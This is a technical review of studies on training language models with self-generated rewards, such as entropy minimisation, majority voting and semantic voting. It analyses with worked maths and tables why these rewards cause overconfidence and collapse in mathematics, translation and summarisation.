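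Other evidence also suggests that memorisation does not fully explain the gains. Mao and colleagues generated their arithmetic problems artificially, so the OLMo models could not have memorised them, yet random rewards still helped. Memorisation is also less likely on LiveCodeBench, which regularly adds new problems. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, EM-RL-token raised the LiveCodeBench score from 18.4% to 24.5%, although EM-FT lowered it to 17.2%.

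### Raising entropy can help too

Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which maximising entropy, with no other reward, improved performance at first and then made training collapse. An early gain from minimising entropy is therefore weak evidence that lower entropy caused it, since raising entropy can produce one too. Even brief training to maximise entropy may be enough to break a bad formatting habit or expose the model to better solutions.

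Agarwal and colleagues respond that entropy minimisation, unlike maximisation, continued to work on large sets of prompts. But they also stopped their runs early. When Gao and colleagues continued training past the tenth update, entropy kept falling while accuracy in mathematics began to decline.

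## Why rewarding confidence leads to overconfidence and collapse

A confidence reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so it can keep rising while accuracy falls. He et al. attribute this to sharpening, in which training moves probability towards the outputs the model already favoured. This raises accuracy when the favoured answer is right and reinforces the mistake when it is wrong. The evidence again comes from tasks with checkable answers, because measuring overconfidence requires knowing which answers are right.

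### How a vote locks in its winner

The best solution to the KL-penalised objective scales each rollout's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. In majority voting, rollouts that reach the winning answer therefore gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ over all the others. Let $p_k$ be the total probability of the winning answer in round $k$. If the updated model becomes the reference model for the next round, then

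$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p_k)}$$

so the odds of the winning answer, $p/(1-p)$, grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ in every round, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and a scatter of other wrong answers 25% of the time. With enough rollouts, the 40% answer wins the vote. With $\beta = 1$, its odds grow by a factor of 2.72 per round, and the percentages change as follows:

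| Round | Winning wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| 1 | 64 | 21 | 15 |
| 2 | 83 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 93 | 4 | 3 |

The model initially gave the two leading answers almost equal probability, then became nearly certain of the wrong one without receiving any new evidence.

The last column shows why the "lucky hits" in TTRL become rare. They come from wrong answers that differ from the winning answer, and these fall from 25% of rollouts at the start to 3% after three rounds. The rewards therefore become less accurate as the model becomes more certain.

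Keeping the original model as the reference would limit the damage, because the optimal probability of the winning answer would stay at 64% however long training continues. But this protection depends on a high $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum is 99.99%, and researchers often use even lower values, such as 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.005 in Intuitor.

Chance can also change the outcome. With only eight rollouts, the right answer would win the first vote a little over 40% of the time, assuming the scattered answers all differ. If it did, one full update would raise its probability to 59% and lower the leading wrong answer's to 25%, and later votes would probably make the model settle on the right answer instead.

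### What a log-probability reward converges to

A reward equal to the log-probability of the whole answer leads to an even more extreme optimum. With a fixed reference model, the objective is

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\log\pi(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -(1-\beta)\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy over complete answers. When $\beta$ is below 1, the first term is highest when the entropy is zero, which means that one answer has all the probability. The second term is highest when that answer is the reference model's likeliest. Both terms therefore reach their maximum at the same point, with everything on a single text. The penalty determines which text wins but does not preserve any variety.

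When $\beta$ is above 1, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$. At $\beta = 2$, for example, each probability is squared and then rescaled. This shifts probability toward the more likely answers without reducing the others to zero.

The log-probability reward and a vote can favour different answers, because the reward scores complete texts and the vote counts only final results. In the example above, the wrong answer's 40% might be spread over many wordings, none with more than 5%, while one wording of the right answer has 10%. Training on the vote would then settle on the wrong answer, while training on the log-probability reward would settle on a correct solution. When a common mistake has a standard phrasing, the reward can just as easily favour the wrong answer where the vote would pick the right one.

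### How fast training should converge

He and colleagues prove that repeated voting drives the winning answer's probability to 1, and that the probability left for other answers shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each update. The theorem assumes that the winner never changes and that its probability rises each time.

Those assumptions don't imply the result. A probability that goes from 40% to 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on rises at every update but never reaches 50%. The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to that round's optimum. If updates cover exactly that fraction, the remaining probability eventually shrinks at each update by a factor of about

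$$1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})$$

This factor equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only when $\eta = 1$, meaning every update reaches the optimum. Real training takes one gradient step and then collects new votes. With $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.94 instead of 0.37, and reducing the remaining probability to a tenth takes about 35 updates instead of two or three.

The proof also treats this limiting rate as a bound on earlier updates, where convergence is slower. Even with full updates, the remaining probability in the example is multiplied by 0.59, then 0.47, then 0.41, and the factor approaches 0.37 only later. The main conclusion, that the winner takes over, still holds despite both problems, because under the stronger assumption the factor stays below a fixed number less than 1, but the takeover doesn't happen at the stated speed.

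He and colleagues tested the prediction on four problems from MATH-500, training the model on each one separately with 1,024 rollouts per update. On each problem, the initial leading answer stayed ahead throughout, rising from between 7% and 15% of the probability to at least 98.5% after 50 updates. However, their ordinary experiments used eight rollouts, which makes early votes much less stable, and by default had no KL penalty, so $\beta$ has no direct counterpart in them. The theorem is therefore best read as explaining the direction of training, not predicting when a run will fail.

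### Early gains and later decline

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition questions. At first, rewarding the majority answer matched or beat rewarding the correct answer. Then the rollouts' agreement with the vote kept rising while the accuracy of the rewards and the test scores fell.

The same rise and fall appeared with four confidence rewards: self-certainty, token-level entropy, trajectory-level entropy and the probability of the whole answer. To check whether poor settings were to blame, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch. Nearly every configuration eventually got worse. A longer run combining the most stable settings still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through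 the data.

Some settings strongly affected how soon the model collapsed. With majority voting, runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer completed a full pass through the data without collapsing. More rollouts identify the model's most likely answer more reliably, so the model converges on it sooner. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because most of those updates used votes from an outdated version of the model. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

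The starting model also mattered. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on worked examples improved first and collapsed later. Among models with about 1.5 billion parameters, the rewards for Qwen2.5 were almost entirely wrong by step 200, but those for a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. Being larger didn't help, since Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

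The results of He et al. support the claim that collapse is the usual outcome of long training on large problem sets for models of up to 8 billion parameters, but not their somewhat stronger conclusion that it is inevitable. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not collapse during the experiment. Self-certainty also remained stable with every number of rollouts they tried, although it barely improved the model.

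### Slow decline, short answers and repetition

All five rewards sharpen the model, but they failed in different ways. Performance declined slowest with majority voting and self-certainty, neither of which collapsed within one pass through the data. The voting reward is based only on final answers, so a model can't raise it by making the wording more predictable. He et al. suggest that self-certainty is gentler because it compares each next-token distribution with a uniform one instead of directly rewarding high probability.

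Answers became extremely short with the probability reward, which has no correction for length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token answer gets 0.00003, so the quickest way for the model to increase its reward is to leave out the reasoning.

The two entropy rewards produced repetition instead. He et al. averaged both over the length of the answer, which rewards predictable padding, and a phrase the model has already repeated several times is very easy for it to predict.

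The trajectory-level entropy and probability rewards both depend only on the log-probability of the sampled answer, but one divides it by length and the other doesn't, and they failed in opposite directions. The form of the collapse therefore depends heavily on how the reward handles length. Correcting for length may prevent one kind of failure, but it doesn't make the reward depend on whether the answer is correct.

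### Training on one problem at a time

If confidence rewards only sharpen existing preferences, they should rarely change which answer the model prefers. He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They tracked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, over 100 updates.

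The greedy answer changed from wrong to right in only 2 of the 25 runs and from right to wrong in 1. In the other 22, the model became more confident, but whether its answer was correct did not change. The outcome mostly depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was correct. In both runs that corrected a mistake, the most confident rollout was usually right even though the greedy answer was wrong at first.

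Training on one problem can still help with another. The researchers trained the model separately on each of six more problems for which the most confident rollout was usually wrong. Each time, the model learned to answer two other problems correctly. But these were the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were already known to respond well to sharpening. The result therefore doesn't show how often improvement spreads between problems.

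This spread may explain the strongest evidence against a simple sharpening account. If training only moved the model's answers to each question towards the initial majority answer, final accuracy could not exceed the accuracy of the initial vote. On a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote before TTRL was 50.8% accurate with 1,024 samples per question. After TTRL, the model's average accuracy was 68.1% without voting. He et al. interpret this as a real gain in ability. Their theorem doesn't rule out such a gain, because it treats each question in isolation and assumes that the winning answer never changes.

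### Better formatting, then weaker reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found a much earlier peak. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems with three rewards: self-certainty and length-averaged versions of token-level and trajectory-level entropy. Scores on three mathematics benchmarks generally rose until about step 20 and then declined, in some cases to below their starting level. Some runs collapsed, with very large updates and a sudden drop in answer length. The specialised Qwen2.5-Math model, however, continued to improve.

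To find out what had improved, the researchers counted right answers from Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 and recorded whether each was in the required format:

| Step | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper reports 235 right answers at step 40, but its breakdown adds up to 261, and the totals for right and wrong answers appear to be swapped. The corrected figures still support the main point, though the loss is 30 right answers instead of 56. In the first 20 steps, the model gained 28 correctly formatted right answers while its total number of right answers fell by two, so a grader that required the correct format would have recorded a clear improvement. The total fell further over the next 20 steps.

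Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern as a shift from too little confidence to too much. At first, the model hesitates and sometimes fails to finish with a usable answer, so more confidence helps. Later, it stops considering alternatives and commits to its first idea. As evidence, they counted transitional words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often appear where the next token is uncertain. Over 80 steps of training with self-certainty, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.007 to 0.003 in Qwen2.5-3B.

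The timing fits this explanation only loosely. In Qwen2.5-3B, most of the fall in the frequency of these words came in the first 20 steps, when scores were rising. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency fell from 0.053 to 0.044 by step 20 and was still 0.044 at step 80. Losing some of these words may be harmless, or even useful if the outputs were rambling. The counts don't establish that losing more of them caused the later mistakes.

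Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little from training with self-certainty or got worse. To investigate why, researchers blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each blend with self-certainty. Blends with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model improved substantially, while those with 20% or more improved little or not at all. The blends that improved substantially had initial entropy of 0.489 or above, and the rest had 0.436 or below.

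Zhang and colleagues conclude that high initial entropy makes a model suitable for this kind of training, but the blending experiment can't separate the effect of entropy from that of formatting. An instruction-tuned model usually formats its answers correctly from the start, so it lacks the main source of early gains. He and colleagues found that base models with high entropy collapsed sooner than fine-tuned versions with lower entropy. Both results are possible if high entropy allows a larger initial gain but doesn't protect against later collapse.

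### Why every question can end up with the same answer

Sharpening alone doesn't explain the most severe failures. If the model settled on its initial majority answer to each question, its accuracy would end up near that of the initial vote, which is usually well above zero. But when He and colleagues collected one set of votes on 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates from it, the model's agreement with the votes reached 100% and its accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero.

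*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, by Shafayat and colleagues, describes an extreme version of this collapse. As the model trained on its own majority votes, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and eventually it gave the same answer to every problem. A model can earn the maximum voting reward this way without using the question, because its rollouts always agree.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism based on the parameters that questions share. In a simplified model, each of $N$ questions has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + for question $i$ are

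$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only that question, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shared influence. In a language model, the shared part could be a preference for short answers, a certain format or a particular number.

The model samples three answers to each question and rewards those that match the vote. If $p$ is the probability of +, the average push on the log-odds is $F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which favours whichever answer is already ahead. Over many updates, this gives

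$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\overline F$ is the average of $F$ over all the questions. The first term comes from the question's own parameter, which changes only when that question comes up in training, so it becomes weaker as $N$ grows. The second term comes from the shared parameter, which every question changes.

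Suppose the model leans towards + on half the questions and towards − on the other half. Their effects on the shared parameter cancel out, and the model moves towards the answer it already favours on each question. Now suppose that chance tips the model slightly towards + on every question. As long as the questions are fairly undecided, with $p$ between 21% and 79%, those leaning towards + now have a larger effect on the shared parameter, and those leaning towards − have a smaller one. The effects no longer cancel out, so the tilt grows. Once the questions are more decided than this, the tilt shrinks.

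The outcome is a race between each question settling on its own answer and the shared tilt changing that answer. Adding questions slows the settling but not the tilt, so collapse becomes likely above a critical number of questions:

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

Here $a$ is the size of the initial log-odds, $F^* = 0.096$ is the highest value of $F$, and 2.6 is a constant that Ding fitted to simulations. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting probability of 62% for each question's favourite answer, the formula gives a threshold of roughly 500 questions, compared with 536 in the simulations. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% below the threshold, but above it accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, while the average reward reached 0.999. He and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model, which remained stable on up to 128 problems and collapsed on 512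 or more.

Ding also trained a small neural network to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version designed to have no shared tilt never collapsed, and adding the tilt back made it collapse. This is good evidence that the mechanism can cause collapse in a real network. In a further experiment, Ding rewarded the network for keeping its two answers balanced across questions. The network no longer gave the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another pattern unrelated to the task.

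The theory was much less successful at predicting which networks would fail. Forecasts based on the untrained network were right 71% of the time, no more often than predicting that every network would collapse. One network started out so confident that the theory predicted almost no risk of collapse, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The forecasts were poor partly because training changes how strongly questions affect each other. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the mechanism is only a plausible explanation of the failures that He, Shafayat and their colleagues found.

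Questions can also influence each other usefully. In Ding's theory, some shared parameters make the model more confident in its most probable answer to each question, instead of pushing it towards the same answer for all of them. If this effect is strong enough, it prevents collapse however many questions there are. It might also explain how training on one mathematics problem can correct the model's answer to another.

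### When greater certainty means greater accuracy

Sharpening would be harmless if a model became certain only when it was right. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) examines when this happens, and proves that a fall in entropy doesn't by itself imply a higher probability of the right answer. In the voting example, the entropy over the three groups of answers falls from 1.08 to 0.30 nats while the probability of the right answer falls from 35% to 4%.

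The researchers tested 16 open models on four sets of questions with definite answers. They stopped each written solution at several points and sampled continuations to estimate the entropy of the final answer and the probability of the correct one. They then correlated this entropy with the negative log-probability of the correct answer. A value near 1 means the model approaches the right answer as it becomes more certain, and a negative value means it moves away. The table gives average correlations for some of the models. ARC has multiple-choice science questions, and the MATH problems are all algebra.

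| Model | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 0.68 | 0.34 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

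Training on instructions and correct solutions generally strengthened the correlation, but it was weaker on harder problems. On the MATH problems, the average correlation was negative for 9 of the 16 models. A model that passes a check on easy questions may therefore still become more confident in its mistakes on hard ones.

The difference between model families matches the results of confidence rewards. The base Qwen models already had a strong positive correlation on GSM8K, while the base Llama and Gemma models had a negative one. This may partly explain why so many successful experiments used Qwen.

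However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee a useful reward. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.49 on MATH, yet Agarwal and colleagues raised its accuracy there by only 0.4 points with EM-RL-token. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tracked certainty within a single solution, whereas a confidence reward has to be highest for the best of several complete solutions. A model could become more accurate as it reasons and still be most confident in a wrong attempt.

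The reverse also occurs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a correlation of −0.77 on MATH, the lowest of all 16, although its smaller relative was the most durable model in He and colleagues' experiments. The study also needed questions with known correct answers, so it doesn't show whether certainty correlates with quality in stories or summaries.

### Measuring overconfidence

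Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups covering 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. It then compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that are right:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_k-\mathrm{conf}_k\big|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$ and $N$ is the total.

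Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 95% confident in 60 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 55% confident in the other 40, of which 22 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.12$. If training makes the model 95% confident in all 100 answers without changing any of them, accuracy stays at 67% but the ECE rises to 0.28. ECE also counts underconfidence as error, so a high value indicates overconfidence only if confidence exceeds accuracy.

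*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured ECE while models repeatedly revised their own answers. The two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, answered multiple-choice questions from the 57 subjects in MMLU. In the simplest method, the model answered a question, then wrote feedback on its answer and revised it, over several rounds. A second method added step-by-step reasoning, and a third began by fine-tuning the model on examples of self-correction.

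Confidence estimates generally became less reliable over the rounds. By the fifth round, fewer of the high-confidence answers were right than in the first. For Llama 2, simple prompting produced the highest expected calibration error (ECE), which approached 0.7. The DeepSeek-trained model started with a much higher ECE than Llama 2 and remained poorly calibrated under every method. Step-by-step reasoning tended to lower the error, especially for Llama 2. Fine-tuning made Llama 2 more accurate and better calibrated than simple prompting alone, but had the opposite effect on the DeepSeek-trained model.

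These experiments are closer to self-judging than to entropy minimisation, because the models responded to their own written feedback and no reward depended on their confidence. They show that self-evaluation can increase overconfidence even without training that sharpens the model. They involve only two fairly small models, one from 2023.

Huang and colleagues then tried to correct the confidence estimates with temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by a number chosen to bring confidence into line with accuracy. They applied it once before the revisions, after every round, or once at the end. In the abstract they recommend recalibrating after every round, but in their detailed results, recalibrating once at the end produced by far the lowest ECE. With the other two schedules, ECE stayed fairly high, and for Llama 2 it was considerably higher than with no recalibration. They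 suggest that each revision shifts the model's confidence and undoes the earlier correction.

One advantage of recalibrating before the first revision was that the DeepSeek-trained model then became steadily more accurate over the rounds. But temperature scaling itself never changes which answer the model ranks first. In the voting example, it could reduce the model's confidence in the wrong answer from 93% to 40%, and the model would still choose that answer.

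## Tests on translation, summarisation and personal values

Almost all the evidence on confidence rewards so far comes from questions with an answer key, but a substitute for an answer key is most needed for translation and summarisation. Jiang and colleagues compared self-judging, entropy minimisation and their own method, semantic voting, on both tasks. Self-judging and entropy minimisation each improved some models but left others unable to produce a usable answer.

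### How semantic voting works

In semantic voting, the model first writes 64 answers to a prompt. A small embedding model called SimCSE then turns each answer into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar two answers are in meaning. It is close to 1 for near-paraphrases.

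Next, a clustering algorithm groups the vectors, and the method keeps only the largest group, $C$. This removes stray answers, such as a "translation" that repeats the source text. Each remaining answer $a_j$, with vector $e_j$, gets the score

$$S(a_j) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(e_j, e_k)$$

The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on it.

Suppose four translations of "Il pleut des cordes" remain after clustering. A real cluster would have at least five, and the similarities below are invented.

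| Translation | Similarity to A | to B | to C | to D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. It's pouring with rain. | – | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| B. It's raining heavily. | 0.90 | – | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| C. It's pouring. | 0.85 | 0.75 | – | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| D. It's raining ropes. | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.55 | – | 0.49 |

The model learns to prefer A to D, the word-for-word version. But if most of the 64 answers had mentioned ropes, the vote would have favoured an answer that did. The illustration in the paper by Jiang and colleagues has this problem. The German phrase "im Boden versinken" describes wanting the ground to swallow you up, but the English candidates shown are literal translations such as "sink into the ground", so voting can only choose the most typical of these.

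Small factual errors are another weak point. In the bridge example, summaries A and C differ only in one date, so their vectors would probably be almost identical, and each would raise the other's score. The summary with the wrong date could easily score highest.

### Results from six models

Jiang and colleagues used instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models translated German, French, Russian and Spanish into English, and summarised news articles and medical abstracts from PubMed. For self-judging, each model graded its 64 answers on Yuan and colleagues' five-point scale. For entropy minimisation, the researchers ranked the answers by trajectory-level entropy. Both methods paired the best answer with the worst for DPO, which used the same settings for every method. The models trained on the test texts without seeing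 the reference translations or summaries.

The table gives some of the results at both extremes. BLEU, used for translation, measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference translation. ROUGE-L, used for summaries, measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that an answer shares with a reference summary.

| Model and task | Untrained | Self-judging | Entropy | Semantic voting |
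|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, news | 20.68 | 0.08 | 23.23 | 20.72 |
| Llama-8B, German | 20.22 | 20.83 | 0 | 20.76 |
| Llama-3B, news | 7.23 | 0.18 | 20.69 | 9.18 |
| Llama-3B, Russian | 3.63 | 1.26 | 11.34 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3B, PubMed | 27.77 | 23.01 | 29.35 | 27.67 |
| Qwen-7B, French | 19.71 | 21.20 | 17.66 | 21.76 |
| Qwen-7B, Spanish | 23.67 | 25.58 | 17.01 | 25.53 |
| Qwen-1.5B, Spanish | 20.11 | 1.94 | 24.32 | 23.46 |

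Three of the 36 combinations of model and task were excluded because the untrained model produced no valid answers. Of the other 33, semantic voting raised the word-overlap score in 32, entropy minimisation in 22 and self-judging in 12. The one small exception for semantic voting was Llama-3B's ROUGE-L score on PubMed, although Jiang and colleagues write that the method beat the untrained model in every setting.

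Semantic voting was the most dependable method, but often not the best. Entropy minimisation scored higher on word overlap in 14 of the 33 combinations, including all six tasks with Llama-3B. Self-judging improved Qwen-7B on all four translation tasks. Semantic voting never added more than 0.6 points for Llama-8B, the strongest translator of the six models. The main results have no margins of error, so gains this small may be noise. There is stronger evidence that semantic voting avoided severe failures. It also took far less time to label the answers.

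Jiang and colleagues also rated the quality of translations with MetricX-24 and of summaries with BLEURT, both of which are trained models. On these measures, entropy minimisation improved only 14 of the 33 combinations. In five of the nine summarisation tests, it raised word overlap but lowered the BLEURT score. For Llama-8B's PubMed summaries, for example, ROUGE-L rose from 29.48 to 33.86 while BLEURT fell from 53.68 to 51.62. Short summaries that reuse the reference's wording but omit some of its content would produce this pattern.

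### Overconfidence, or answers that a program could not read?

The experiment doesn't test Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that semantic voting is more stable because it avoids the model's overconfidence. Showing overconfidence would require comparing each model's confidence, or the grades it gave itself, with the quality of the same answers after training. The most extreme scores also have a simpler explanation.

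The prompts included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, using a LaTeX command, so that a program could extract it. After entropy minimisation, Llama-8B scored 0 on German on both BLEU and the measure derived from MetricX. The second measure is $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the predicted error rating, so even a terrible translation would score above zero. In the table, untrained models that produced no valid answers also score 0 on both measures. The trained model had therefore almost certainly stopped producing answers that the program could extract, so its scores do not measure how well it could still translate.

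Formatting problems also affected the starting scores. The untrained Qwen-3B gave no valid summaries, while the smaller Qwen-1.5B gave valid ones for the news articles. Llama-3B scored 7.23 on news and Llama-1B 16.86, although the larger model is unlikely to be so much worse at summarising. Jiang and colleagues had excluded badly formatted answers from the main experiment, but in a further test they used them as the rejected half of each pair. Llama-1B's score on Spanish rose to 10.04, compared with 6.89 for ordinary semantic voting and 5.47 before training. The change lowered the score of Qwen-1.5B, which already followed the format.

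Some of entropy minimisation's largest gains may therefore come from correcting the format of a model's answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, where the models that improved most had initially scored at or near zero because they struggled to follow instructions.

Answer length could explain both the gains and the failures. Jiang and colleagues mention no correction for length in their entropy score, so the lowest-entropy answer of 64 will usually be one of the shortest. Most models had a limit of 512 tokens at test time, and the translation prompt asked them to think step by step first. Training a rambling model to be brief would help it reach the boxed answer before the limit.

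Self-judging may have the opposite effect, since judges tend to prefer longer responses, which are more likely to be cut off before the boxed answer. Jiang and colleagues had already raised the limit to 800 tokens for Qwen-7B because its long reasoning was being cut off. Qwen-7B also benefited most from self-judging, although it may simply have been a better judge.

Length alone can't explain a complete loss of valid answers, because both answers in every training pair had the correct format. DPO may have contributed, because it can lower the probability of both answers as long as it lowers the rejected one's more. The model can then start producing text that resembles neither.

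Self-judging damaged Llama-3B on every task, while entropy minimisation improved its word-overlap score on every task. On translation, Qwen-7B showed largely the reverse pattern. If overconfidence were the main cause of the failures, one would expect the same models to fail under both methods, though it may still have played a part. Answer lengths and the share of unreadable answers would help to establish the cause, but the published scores combine unreadable answers with bad ones.

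### Does the vote measure quality?

Because random rewards can improve some Qwen models in mathematics, Jiang and colleagues tested whether any preference pairs would have worked. They reversed every pair, making the lowest-scoring answer the preferred one. Models trained on the reversed pairs always did worse than those trained on the original pairs, and nearly always worse than the untrained model. The reversed pairs generally did the most harm where the original pairs had helped most.

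This is good evidence that the direction of the labels matters. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiment, by contrast, even rewarding incorrect answers helped. But reversing the pairs can't show which property of the preferred answers helps. If the vote mostly favoured answers of typical length, the reversed pairs would mostly favour answers of unusual length.

A more direct check compared the vote's ranking of translations with MetricX's. The Kendall correlation was between 0.10 and 0.24, so the two rankings agreed on 55% to 62% of pairs. This agreement is weak, but it is stronger for pairs made up of the top-ranked and bottom-ranked translations. For normally distributed scores, a Kendall correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.3, which was enough to order most pairs correctly in the earlier best-and-worst-of-64 example.

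When semantic voting supplied the reward for GRPO, average translation results were competitive with those of EMPO and a trajectory-level entropy reward, but performance fluctuated much more than with EMPO. GRPO uses every answer, including those in the middle of a noisy ranking, and magnifies trivial differences by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Grouping the scores into five levels made training steadier. Some of the stability in the main experiment must therefore come from DPO and from using only the extreme answers.

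Semantic voting avoids self-evaluation but still relies partly on human labels, because the version of SimCSE that Jiang and colleagues used was trained on sentence pairs labelled by people. The choice of embedding model made little difference to Qwen-1.5B, but Llama-1B's average BLEU score rose from 3.60 to 5.13 with SimCSE and fell to 3.54 with DeBERTa-v3.

The improvements partly carried over to new texts. On older translation test sets that the models had not trained on, Qwen-1.5B's average BLEU score rose from 18.6 to 20.9 and Llama-1B's from 7.3 to 8.2, although Llama-1B got worse at French. Training also made answers more alike, so semantic voting itself has a sharpening effect. The spread in meaning among Qwen-7B's German translations fell by about a fifth.

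### Self-judged translation that worked

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had much better results with self-judging in *SSR-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate between Chinese and English using 13,130 sentences without translations. The model wrote sixteen translations of each sentence and scored them from 0 to 100, and the researchers used GRPO to train it on those scores. The judging prompt required a score of zero for text in the wrong language, added commentary or several alternative translations. A separate reward checked the format.

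On test sets separate from the training sentences, the average of two automatic quality metrics rose from 74.0 to 87.4 for Chinese to English and from 75.3 to 86.4 for English to Chinese. However, the starting model had not learned to follow instructions. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 85.2 and 81.8, so the gains over it were only 2.2 and 4.6 points, though these are still substantial for a model with no reference translations.

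The method's success varied with the language. On one metric, the score for English to Kazakh rose from 16.3 to 79.1, but the score for English to Gujarati rose only from 15.0 to 23.5, perhaps because the model knew too little Gujarati to judge the translations. For English to Chinese, specialised reward models trained on human ratings gave better results than self-judging.

These results make it unlikely that small models are inherently unable to judge their own translations. Compared with Jiang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues used a finer scale, fresh answers at every step and explicit penalties for unusable output, and they allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Because all of these changed at once, it isn't clear which mattered most.

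### Health advice and physicians' criteria

Self-judging produced a larger gain on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote detailed marking criteria. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B write four responses to each conversation and check them against that conversation's criteria, about eleven on average. Each response's reward was the number of points it earned divided by the maximum possible.

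After the model trained on 4,000 easier conversations, its score on 1,000 harder ones rose from 0.147 to 0.500, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. GPT-5 scored 0.462. A model trained with a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B as its judge reached 0.446, so letting the judge change along with the model did not visibly lower the score and may have raised it.

The untrained Qwen3-32B was a lenient judge, scoring its own responses to the harder conversations at 0.288, almost twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them. Leniency that raises every response's score equally cancels out in GRPO. Checking one specific criterion at a time also leaves less room for general preferences about style.

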